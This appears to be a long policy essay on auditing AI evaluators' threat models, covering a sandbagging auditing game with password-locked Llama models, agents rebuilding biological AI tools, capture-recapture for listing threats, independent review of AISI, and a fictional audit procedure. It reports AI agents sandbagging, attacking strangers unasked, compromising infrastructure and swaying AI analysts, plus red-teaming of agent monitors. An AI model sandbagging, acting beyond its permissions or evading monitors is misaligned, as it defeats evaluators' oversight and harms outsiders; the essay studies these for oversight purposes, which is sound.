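*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3. It trained two to sandbag, which meant doing worse on some tests unless a password was present. The password let the organisers check what the models could really do. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any model odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

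In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers. Random guessing would do at least that badly about one time in five, so the result doesn't prove that the methods are worse than guessing, but it doesn't suggest that they are reliable.

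In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by labeling all five as sandbaggers. This implies that it still suspected the honest ones.

False positives are a serious problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that four models in 100 sandbag, and that a method flags all four but also half of the other 96. It would flag 52 models, and only one in 13 of them would be sandbagging. A regulator couldn't delay releases on that basis, and evaluators would soon ignore the method's results.

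AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* covers ten detection methods, though the researchers tried several only after the game, when they already knew the answers. It reports that methods relying on a model's visible outputs were largely ineffective, while methods that look at its internal activity were more promising but easily confused.

Training a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test worked best, and it restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. But an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do can give every model the same brief training and use the higher of its scores before and after. Detecting sandbagging would still be useful because a model that hides its ability may be deceptive in other ways.

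This remedy works only if somebody can write a correct answer, which is much easier for a quiz question than for a long, open-ended project. The evaluator also needs enough access to train the model, which AISI says outside testers often don't get. A threat model that assumes AISI could remove sandbagging if necessary therefore also assumes that developers will grant this access.

The game may have been harder or easier than real life. The red team built the underperformance in directly, as a dishonest developer might. A model that sandbagged on its own might have to think about when to do it, and its written reasoning could give it away. It might also resist the training that worked so well in the game. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and a handful of models, which they say is too few to estimate a detection rate. But the game does show that capable people working under time pressure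 can fail to detect sandbagging, so the fact that evaluators haven't caught a model doing it is much weaker evidence than it sounds.

### "This barrier holds"

Some biological AI tools could help with dangerous work as well as with medicine, so their developers may decide to restrict who can use them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the US security non-profit NTI, recommends different levels of access depending on how risky the tool is and what kind of use a person needs. It adds that managed access provides a way to oversee how people use a tool. This approach assumes that people who are refused access can't make their own copy.

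AISI and SecureBio tested that assumption in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four AI agents either the summary of a scientific paper or the whole paper, and asked them to build the tool it described. Each agent had the training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours, but no internet access. The researchers compared each copy with the original tool on one measure of performance, where 100% means that the copy did as well as the original.

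The researchers chose three tools. ProteinMPNN finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3 invents new shapes. Both are already free to download. The third tool designs molecules. Its code is secret, and the researchers don't name it because of commercial sensitivity.

The table gives each agent's best of three attempts with the full paper.

| Agent | Molecule designer (secret code) | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
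|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101% | 113% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 94% | Did not build the tool |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100% | 82% | 55% |

An attempt cost between about $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool. The results in the first two columns are striking because rebuilding a scientific tool used to take a team of specialists. Scores above 100% mean only that the agents concentrated on the one measure that counted, not that they built better tools.

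The scores in the last column also overstate what the agents achieved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored up to 105%, but its program looked up known proteins instead of generating new ones. Between 86% and 98% of its structures nearly matched entries in a public database. In Claude Opus 5's two best attempts, almost every protein lacked a common structural feature that 98 of the original tool's 100 proteins had. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that no agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3.

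The results don't show that RFdiffusion3 is safe from copying either. Its published training code also scored 0% when the researchers ran it with the same processor and time limit. The agents may have failed because 12 hours was too short for anyone to succeed, and an attacker can take longer. The software an agent works through can matter just as much. In a smaller experiment with ProteinMPNN, Kimi K3's score fell from 72% to 0% when the researchers changed that software, probably because the model couldn't use the new set-up properly. An evaluator who had tried only the second set-up would have concluded that the barrier held.

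The experiment may also make copying look easier than it is. Only one of the three tools was secret, and it was the simplest. The measure for that tool was whether the molecules it designed were chemically valid, which doesn't show that they would do anything useful. The agents may also have remembered parts of the public tools from their training. An AI judge found signs of this in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only three of the 24 attempts at the secret tool.

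The training data was the biggest help the agents were given. A real attacker would have to find, collect and clean it, and for some dangerous tools it might not be public. The researchers suggest that controls on data deserve more study. Repeating the experiment without supplying the data would show how much protection those controls could give.

The results suggest that keeping the code secret won't do much to protect a simple tool whose data is available. Keeping the details of the method secret may not add much either. Agents averaged 84.5% on ProteinMPNN with only the summary and 92.2% with the full paper, although memory may have helped them in both cases. If someone can rebuild a tool for $20, restricting the original may inconvenience honest scientists more than attackers, and nobody can oversee how people use the copy. A more complex tool may still be worth restricting. To find out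 which case applies, a developer could have agents try to rebuild its tool before choosing an access level, and repeat the test when better agents come out.

### Testing the list of threats

Each of these experiments started with an assumption that somebody had already written down. A threat that nobody has listed never gets tested. But a method biologists use to count fish can also estimate how many threats are missing.

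To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then later catches some more. If two-thirds of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two-thirds of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for lists.

Suppose two teams separately list the routes by which AI could contribute to a catastrophe. The first team lists 20 routes and the second lists 15, with 10 in common. The first team therefore found 10 of the second team's 15 routes, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all routes, its 20 routes imply a total of 30. In general:

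estimated total = (first list × second list) / routes in common = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different routes, because 20 plus 15 counts the shared ones twice. That leaves about five that neither team saw.

With lists this short, the estimate is rough. A standard formula for the margin of error gives a range from zero to about 11 missing routes. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same route. One team might write "stealing a model's weights" and the other "bribing an employee to copy them". Someone who matched the lists loosely and found 13 routes in common would estimate that one was missing, while someone who matched them strictly and found seven would estimate 15.

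A more serious problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently. Two groups of biosecurity experts who studied the same subjects, read the same reports and attended the same conferences will tend to think of the same dangers and miss the same ones. This increases the overlap, and because the overlap is the denominator, the estimate goes down.

Suppose there are 60 routes, but people with this training would think of only 30. The first team finds 20 of those 30 and the second finds 15. By chance alone, they would have about 10 in common, as before. The formula again gives a total of 30, which implies that five routes are missing when the true number is 35, and no one could detect the error from the two lists alone.

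The same thing can happen without any shared training, because both teams will list the obvious dangers, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. If the teams instead divide the work, so that one concentrates on biology and the other on hacking, their lists will have little in common and the formula will greatly exaggerate the number of dangers that both missed.

AISI's history shows how two teams with the same starting point could miss the same threat. Before July 2026, two teams that both assumed a human attacker using a model as a tool would probably have agreed on most routes and left out agents that attack strangers unasked. Similarly, GovAI describes how specialists first divided biological AI risks into chatbots that help novices and biological tools that help experts. Two teams using that division could both miss a chatbot that builds or operates a biological tool.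 The Frontier Model Forum warns that such combinations may have abilities that go unnoticed when each part is tested alone.

The teams should therefore be as different as possible. One might consist of AISI's virologists and cyber specialists, and the other of accident investigators, fraud detectives and laboratory technicians. They need the same definition of harm and the same amount of time, but they shouldn't see the official list or each other's work until they have finished. Institutes that already test models together could each supply a team, as long as they haven't agreed on what to worry about.

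Even then, the estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two teams with the same brief find few routes in common, the official list is probably far from complete. But many shared routes could mean either that the teams found nearly everything or that they think alike. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and one missing route could matter more than the 25 that the teams found.

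### What a failed attack can't show

A red team can prove that a gap exists with a single success. For example, if one agent rebuilds a secret tool, that shows secrecy didn't protect the tool. But if a red team fails, the barrier may be sound, or the team may have lacked the time, skill or imagination to get past it.

An evaluator can test how well a red team finds faults by planting some and counting how many the team finds, as AISI did when it trained two models to sandbag. If a team finds nine out of ten planted faults, its failure to find any real ones is stronger evidence that there are none than if it had found only two. But people can only plant the kinds of faults they have thought of, so a high score is little evidence that the team would find a kind nobody has imagined. A red team can therefore never prove that no gaps remain. When it reports that it found nothing, it should also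 say who looked, for how long, with what access to the model, and how many planted faults they missed.

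## Who could review an evaluator independently, and on what terms?

In its 4 August 2026 account of its July incident, AISI said it intended to work on an independent review with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents. The two were still deciding what the review would cover.

No result appears to have been published yet. METR's *Updates*, which lists its posts up to 5 November 2026, doesn't include a review of AISI, and neither does AISI's blog. METR may still be working on the review, or may have given AISI its findings privately.

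METR could review only the incident, asking why the agents had open internet access and why nobody was watching them. To audit AISI's threat model, it would also have to ask which of AISI's other judgements were formed when models were weaker. For example, AISI may be relying on an old belief about how much trouble novices have in a laboratory, which METR could not discover from transcripts of a hacking test.

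In AISI's October follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues studied how Mythos 5 reasons about its targets. Their work helps explain the model's part in the incident, but not how AISI decides when to re-examine an assumption.

METR has some experience with the wider kind of review. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR then asked for more non-public evidence. METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk assessments, and published its reviews of parts of the February 2026 and August 2026 reports within roughly three months of each. The American bioterrorism review, by comparison, took 25 months.

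During the 2025 review, Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged questions and evidence. That probably improved the argument, but readers of the final versions may not see which weak points METR found and Anthropic then fixed. If METR reviews AISI in the same way, it should keep a dated record of its first findings.

### Is METR independent enough?

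METR doesn't answer to AISI and knows a great deal about AI agents, but it would need biologists to help judge the assumptions about novices and viruses. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. That is seven times CAISI's reported annual budget, though METR may spend it over several years.

However, METR depends on developers. It acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens for its work. This matters for the July incident because METR, as reviewer, would have to divide responsibility between AISI, which left the internet open, and Anthropic, whose model attacked a stranger, while needing Anthropic's models for its own work.

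METR also runs tests much like AISI's, so it may find AISI's settings as normal as AISI did. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That is reassuring about METR's tests so far, but it doesn't show that METR would have objected to AISI's plan before July.

### How OpenAI's terms shaped METR's findings

METR carried out two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, both with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe a pilot in which they stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

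| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three | Two |
| Time | Six days on site, between 29 July and mid-August | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
| Material | More than 1,000 transcripts | Code, monitor settings, documents and about a dozen interviews |
| Period covered | One week of a two-month episode | The system as it stood on and before 21 July |
| Public result | 91-page report | Broad summary of a 61-page internal report |

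OpenAI initially offered the Hugging Face investigators two days, then invited them back twice to deal with unanswered questions, for a total of six days. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Indian Express, that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over that time. They learned about the complex way the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. A report based on two days of investigation would have been different, and its readers could not have known what was missing.

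The shortage of time also affected the method. The investigators could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Even if all three were there for all six days, each would have had to read more than 55 extremely long transcripts a day. They stayed until ten at night and used AI models, including some similar to those that had carried out the attack, to do much of the analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Seemingly administrative restrictions, such as where people may read the files, can therefore bias the conclusions.

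OpenAI also limited the outside investigation to one week. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, objected that this covered only a small part of the episode and arguably not the most important part, since the agents had also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the full two months in less depth, so readers must rely mostly on the company's own account for the rest of that period.

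A similar limit would weaken a review at AISI even more. A reviewer who could see only the records from the four days of the attacks would learn a lot about Mythos 5 but almost nothing about why nobody had reconsidered the decision to allow internet access.

The pilot gave reviewers much deeper access but let them tell the public less. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose such redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

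OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The fixes may have worked, but the public has independent evidence of the problems and only OpenAI's word that it fixed them. AISI is in a similar position. It has announced tighter network controls and real-time monitoring since July, and a reviewer whose access ended before those changes couldn't confirm that they work.

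Anthropic has agreed to better terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents, which are separate from AISI's. Anthropic says METR will have wide-ranging access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI would find it hard to justify giving METR less access.

### The other candidates

No existing reviewer is strong on every criterion. The table compares five kinds of reviewer by what they would bring to a review of AISI or CAISI.

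| Reviewer | Skill | Access to secrets | Usual funding | Depends on developers? | Depends on the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profits such as METR | Strong on AI agents, weaker on biology | By negotiation | Outside funders, plus free tokens from developers | Yes, for models and computing | Only for access |
| Other countries' institutes | Strong on most of the same subjects | Possible between allies | Their own governments | Yes, for models | Often, through joint work |
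| Academies | Strong on biology and risk, slower on AI | By arrangement | Often the body under review | Little | Often, for the commission |
| Cleared expert panels | Varies with the members | Best | Government | Only through members' other work | Yes, if it picks the members |
| Commercial auditors | Strong on cyber | By contract | Fees | Yes, if developers are clients | Yes, if it pays |

Commercial auditors already test models and can start quickly. Irregular is one example, but it worked with AISI on the token-limit study, which would make it an awkward reviewer of AISI's cyber assumptions. It has also had problems with its own testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, which left them with different expectations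 about how tests with internet access would run.

A popular contractor can also spread one mistake to many clients. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. If an official institute hired that firm to review its tests, the firm might wrongly assume that they were offline too, and approve them.

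Academies have little to gain from the success of any AI company, and they can recruit the virologists METR lacks. Panels with security clearances are the only listed candidates designed to compare the attackers an evaluator imagines with intelligence about real ones. The selection of members is a weak point for both, because an evaluator that chooses people it respects will tend to choose people who think as it does.

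The sensible course for AISI is to combine different kinds of reviewer. An academy could run the review and appoint its members, with METR supplying specialists in AI agents and a few members with security clearance reading the material on attackers. Somebody other than AISI should pay for the review. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, for example, could commission it, since it already has an open inquiry into AI security, though it can appoint advisers more easily than it can obtain secret files.

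### When two institutes agree

Governments already have a form of peer checking. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings institutes together to agree on good practice, and it met in Seoul in July 2026. Its members have run joint tests of AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. The British and American institutes also agreed in April 2024 on plans to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year.

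The American and British institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 concluded that the Chinese model trailed leading closed American models on cyber capability. British involvement makes the result more credible in one respect, because the US government has an obvious interest in an American lead and Britain has less of one. Working together, the two institutes could also catch ordinary errors, such as a wrongly configured model.

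A joint assessment is much less useful for checking what the two institutes have in common. For example, the simulated network they used had no active defenders. If that makes it a poor guide to real attacks, both institutes will err in the same direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two institutes has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong verdict on a model. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. Now suppose that they share a threat model that has a 10% chance of misleading both, and that unrelated mistakes account for the rest of each institute's 20%. The chance that both are wrong is then about 11%.

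Adding more institutes would barely help if they all used the same threat model. With ten institutes, there would still be a 10% chance that all of them were wrong, compared with about one in ten million if their mistakes were unrelated. A minister who hears that ten countries agree therefore needs to know whether each country did its own analysis.

Common methods let institutes in the international network compare results between countries, and they spare small institutes from building everything themselves. But the more closely the institutes follow one another, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. Staff exchanges have the same drawback, since people take their assumptions with them.

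The institutes could keep most of the benefits by sharing software and statistical methods while writing their threat models separately. Each would run its own tests before comparing results, and they should publish any differences before trying to resolve them. The small gap between the two official scores for GLM-5.2 became public only because CAISI had already published its score on its own.

### The dispute over British access

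A foreign institute also has to stay on good terms with the country whose models it tests. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request after Politico revealed it.

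Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners received the models. That reason implies a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay can still prevent testing before release.

AISI had already missed one model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had not provided. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, but pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the new request as the second in a month for which Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

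The administration appears to have backed down within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that developers could again share models with AISI before release. That month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, he added that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on someone else's technology.

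The dispute affects testing more than it does the review of assumptions. A reviewer can read AISI's reasons for worrying about novices without running Mythos 5.1, but needs the model to check an assumption by experiment. The newest models are also the most likely to have made an old assumption false.

It also makes AISI a less convincing reviewer of CAISI. Washington can ask companies to withhold models, and British officials would have to consider that before publishing harsh criticism of an American threat model. CAISI would face less pressure when reviewing AISI, because Britain has no major AI developer that could withhold models from it. An institute in a third country might speak more freely about both, but it would face the same pressure as AISI if it tests American models.

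### What terms should a reviewer ask for?

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published on 28 July, sets out which questions an outside investigation should answer, what access it might need and how to share the findings. The Decoder describes METR as pressing for independent investigations of root causes. METR staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*.

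Those proposals are mainly about AI companies, but a government evaluator raises many of the same problems. The reviewers, not AISI, should decide how far back to look and which staff to interview. They need the drafts in which staff first set out an assumption, as well as the polished version. They should also be able to return to follow up surprises and to check that AISI has made the changes it promised.

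Some developers will resist even a review of AISI, because its files contain information about their models. Reuters reported that companies fear outside evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals. AISI could show reviewers its reasoning about attackers after removing details of a model's training. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, argues that investigators already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

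Security is a better reason for caution, as METR's own record shows. In March 2026, someone stole a key from a server that one of its researchers had set up, and used it for three weeks to run up about $600,000 of usage on public AI models. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit that could have alerted it. In May, METR discovered that a flaw in a public website could have exposed some sensitive data about models. METR believes that no attacker obtained sensitive information in either case. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones.

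A review of AISI's biological work could involve material more dangerous to leak than a stolen key, such as a list of the steps where attackers get stuck and AI now helps. Reviewers should read that material on government premises and leave it there. OpenAI's terms show the risk of this arrangement, since the host decides how much time reviewers get. AISI should therefore guarantee a minimum period of access, extend it if the reviewers say they need more time, and let them choose their own analysis tools, subject to a check by security staff.

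The contract should also cover what happens when a reviewer finds something embarrassing to AISI. AISI could correct factual errors and ask for redactions, but the reviewers should be free to disclose how much they removed and at whose request. Before METR published an account of its own security lapses, it showed the draft to several of the AI companies it works with and made what it called minor wording changes. There is no reason to doubt that description, but readers could have judged for themselves if METR had listed the changes.

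Legislators should hear from the reviewers directly. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, given to a subcommittee on 30 September, METR's president calls it critical for policymakers to have reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems. MPs could ask anyone who reviews AISI what they observed and which questions the terms of access stopped them from answering.

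### Who reviews the reviewer?

If METR reviews AISI, having another body review METR, and another review that body, wouldn't give much more protection. Each new review would take time, and the reviewer would probably come from the same small group of specialists as the last. Statutory bodies can check that a review was honest and followed its terms, but they would struggle to say whether its conclusions about AI agents were right.

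A review is more useful when people with different interests examine the same assumption and publish where they disagree. AISI and Anthropic came close to this on 23 October, when each published an analysis of how Mythos 5 behaved in AISI's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) looks at all nine runs in which the model took unsanctioned actions.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Anthropic had good reason to want a different result, so its agreement is stronger evidence than a second opinion from a friendly institute would be. That evidence is still incomplete because both analyses started from the same incident.

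XenoSpectrum also reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic benefits if its training worked, while AISI has an interest in finding that the models recognised the test, because that would make skilled evaluators more necessary. The next step is to test the newer models in conditions they can't distinguish from real use, which doesn't require deciding which organisation is more trustworthy.

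The same approach would work for AISI's biological threat models. Developers of open models have a reason to look for exaggerated dangers, and biosecurity groups have a reason to look for missed ones. Each could comment on the same assumptions and evidence, with AISI's reply alongside. Neither should make the final decision, a role people mistakenly gave Team B, and both should state who funds them.

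Reviewers also need critics who don't have to ask permission. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw in METR's website. Shlegeris publicly criticised the scope of the Hugging Face investigation even though Redwood's own chief scientist had taken part.

Secret assumptions are harder to review, because only cleared people can argue about them. Two cleared reviewers with different employers could each write an opinion before seeing the other's. Even if both opinions stay classified, AISI could publish how many assumptions the reviewers examined and how many they disagreed on. A parliamentary committee could then ask what AISI did about the disagreements.

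## What would a complete audit of a threat model involve?

No government evaluator appears to have published a complete audit of its threat model, so this section constructs a procedure and illustrates it with a fictional evaluator, the Bureau. The Bureau has told ministers that a new AI model poses a "low" risk of chemical and biological misuse, meaning that the model would add fewer than 0.5 attacks a year. It counts any deliberate attack that injures at least one person. The Bureau's numbers are also fictional, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

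Parts of the procedure resemble what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes for auditing AI companies. Under that proposal, audit findings would state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when a key assumption stops being true. A government evaluator's verdict could work the same way.

### Write the assumption register

The auditors start from the verdict and work backwards, asking what would have to be true for each step to follow. A verdict of "low" depends on how many people will try to attack and how much the AI model helps them. The estimate of how much it helps depends on a volunteer trial that used older models and gave every participant a working laboratory. The auditors record each assumption in an assumption register, along with the evidence for it, its owner (the person who has to keep it up to date) and the finding that would overturn it.

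| | Assumption | Evidence | Owner | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone novices account for nearly all the added risk | Novices far outnumber trained people | Head of biology | The model raises a trained group's chance of success by 3 percentage points |
| 2 | About 100 novices a year will try | Police and intelligence estimates | Threat analyst | An estimate of 250 or more |
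| 3 | The model raises a novice's chance of success by 0.2 points | A trial with last year's models | Trial leader | A rise of 0.5 points with current models |
| 4 | Suppliers refuse suspicious orders | A two-year-old industry survey | Policy adviser | More than one in ten test orders gets through |
| 5 | The tests drew out the model's full ability | Scores levelled off at 10 million tokens | Head of testing | Scores rise by 5 points with ten times the budget |
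| 6 | Harm requires a person who wants it | No unsanctioned attacks in 500 simulated runs | Nobody | One confirmed case, in any laboratory |

The Bureau's staff had never written down the first entry because it hadn't occurred to them to consider anyone else, so the auditors should draft their own register before they read the Bureau's. The blank in the owner column is also a finding. Before July 2026, it seems to have been no one's job to revisit AISI's judgement about internet access.

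The last column is the hardest to fill in. No experiment could clearly contradict the assumption that "novices lack practical skills", whereas a trial could easily contradict the figure of 0.2 points. Evaluators who can't say what would change their minds should probably mark the entry as a judgement.

AISI already writes down many assumptions for individual tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test conditions for the Zero Energy result, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network. Automated software protected the network's computers, but no person or AI responded to the attack. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off, the software lacked recent security updates, and there were no cloud services or real users.

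AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' ability, since better tools or a human helper might have got more out of them, but not the danger to a well-defended company, because several of those conditions made the network easier to attack. A register would list the models' ability, which the test may understate, separately from the danger to such a company, which it may overstate.

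### Rank the entries

The auditors can't check everything, so they rank the entries by how far each could change the verdict. They start with the Bureau's own estimate:

extra attacks a year = people × share who try × rise in their chance of success

The Bureau assumes that 10,000 novices have the motive and means to consider an attack and that 1% of them try each year. The model raises their chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, which gives 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.2 extra successful attacks a year.

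The auditors then add the people the Bureau left out. Suppose there are 50 groups with laboratory training, 20% of them try each year, and the model raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points. That gives 50 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.5 extra successful attacks a year. This raises the total to 0.7, which is no longer "low", and the omitted groups account for 71% of it.

No refinement of the novice test would reveal this, because a larger trial would only make the figure of 0.2 more precise.

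The Bureau may have ignored trained groups because it thought about uplift as a ratio. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, it triples that chance, whereas raising a trained group's chance from 30% to 35% multiplies it by less than 1.2. But the trained group's chance rises by 5 percentage points and the novice's by only 0.2, so the model adds 25 times as much risk to each attempt by a trained group.

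The figure of 5 points is a guess, and the Bureau can fairly say so. The auditors can avoid arguing about it by calculating how large a rise would change the verdict. The groups make ten attempts a year, and another 0.3 attacks a year would reach the Bureau's limit, so the verdict changes at a rise of 3 points. This is the figure in the register, and it gives the Bureau something specific to test.

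The auditors do the same for the other entries, changing one at a time.

| Entry | Plausible range | Extra attacks a year | Could it change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained groups | They add between 0 and 0.5 attacks | 0.2 to 0.7 | Yes |
| 3. Help for novices | A rise of 0 to 0.6 points | 0 to 0.6 | Yes |
| 2. Novices who try | 50 to 200 a year | 0.1 to 0.4 | Not alone |
| 4. Suppliers | If screening fails, the rise for novices doubles | 0.2 to 0.4 | Not alone |
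| 5. Full ability | The true rise for novices is up to half as large again | 0.2 to 0.3 | Not alone |
| 6. Agents acting unasked | No person to count | Unknown | Unknown |

Changing one entry at a time can miss combined effects. If 200 novices try each year and screening has failed, the model adds 200 × 0.004 = 0.8 attacks a year, although neither change would be enough by itself. The auditors should therefore test pairs of entries too, especially pairs with a common cause. For example, news of one successful attack could easily inspire more attempts and show people which supplier to use.

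The ranking can also count against a warning. If the Bureau had rated the risk "high" because of novices, and a trial with current models found no rise, that rating would lose most of its support.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives a poisoning that injures one person the same weight as an epidemic. Suppose a novice's attack injures two people on average and a trained group's injures 200. The novices then cause 0.4 injuries a year and the groups cause 100, so the omitted share rises from 71% of attacks to more than 99% of injuries. The auditors should therefore rank the entries by expected injuries, or rank the worst attacks separately.

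It also assumes that the model doesn't affect how many people try. But fear of failure is one of the barriers that keep novices from trying, and a confident chatbot could weaken it. A fuller version compares attempts and success rates with and without AI:

extra attacks = people × (share who try with AI × success with AI − share who try without AI × success without AI)

If the model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3% and the share who try from 1% to 1.5%, it adds 10,000 × (0.015 × 0.003 − 0.01 × 0.001) = 0.35 attacks. That is 75% more than the simple formula gives. A trial with paid volunteers couldn't detect the difference, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

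Attackers also adapt and deal with one another. A trained group might write instructions for novices, and then the two rows of the calculation would no longer be separate. The sixth entry doesn't fit this calculation, because an agent that attacks strangers unasked isn't helping anyone. To assess that entry, the Bureau would have to count how often agents run with access to the outside world and estimate how often those runs do harm.

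So the formula is good for deciding what to check first, but it would be a mistake to present its figure of 0.7 attacks a year as a forecast.

### Choose a check for each entry

It is often best to start with an easy check that could make a harder one unnecessary. A trial with experienced biologists could test entry 1, but it would be slow and difficult to run safely. Reviewers with security clearance could first ask the intelligence agencies how many trained groups there are. If there are two instead of 50, then even a rise of 5 points adds only 0.02 attacks a year, and the Bureau can put off the trial. The same reviewers could look at entry 2.

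Checking entry 5 only requires repeating the tests with a larger token budget. A median run with GPT-6.2 Astra costs $168 even on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber test, according to Help Net Security, so a dozen runs would cost around $2,000. For entry 4, staff could place harmless orders that should trigger a refusal. Entry 6 requires running simulations on a closed network and having someone read what the agents did as well as their scores.

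Entry 3 needs a new trial with current models, which the Bureau can't run in a week. In the meantime, it could test volunteers on only the one or two steps where participants in the old trial usually failed. This would show whether the old result is still a reasonable guide, though it wouldn't measure the overall rise.

These checks cover only what is in the register. To look for missing entries, a second team should write its own list without seeing the first. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how much both teams have missed. The auditors need to be independent of the Bureau and, as a group, to know biology, AI agents and intelligence work.

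### Get a written answer, then publish

The Bureau gets the draft twice. The first time, it may correct factual errors, such as the wrong version of a test, and it publishes its corrections. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies the same chance to correct errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The second time, the Bureau responds to each finding by accepting it, rejecting it with evidence, or saying when it will decide.

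To answer the finding, the Bureau would need evidence that AI raises trained groups' success rate by less than 3 points, or that there are far fewer such groups. Replying that trained groups don't need a chatbot would not be enough, even if true, because a group that succeeds 30% of the time without AI could still succeed 35% of the time with it.

If the Bureau has no such evidence, it can change its verdict to "low for novices, not assessed for trained groups" without having to announce that the risk is high. Ministers may find this less convenient than a single word, but they would know which groups had been assessed.

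The Bureau then publishes the register, the ranking and its reply, under redaction rules it set in advance. For example, it might give the number of trained groups only as a broad range and leave out which suppliers failed the test orders.

Publication should also be quick. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but did not publish this until May. Until then, readers of its December report had a figure of eight months, which AISI no longer believed.

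### Keep score of predictions

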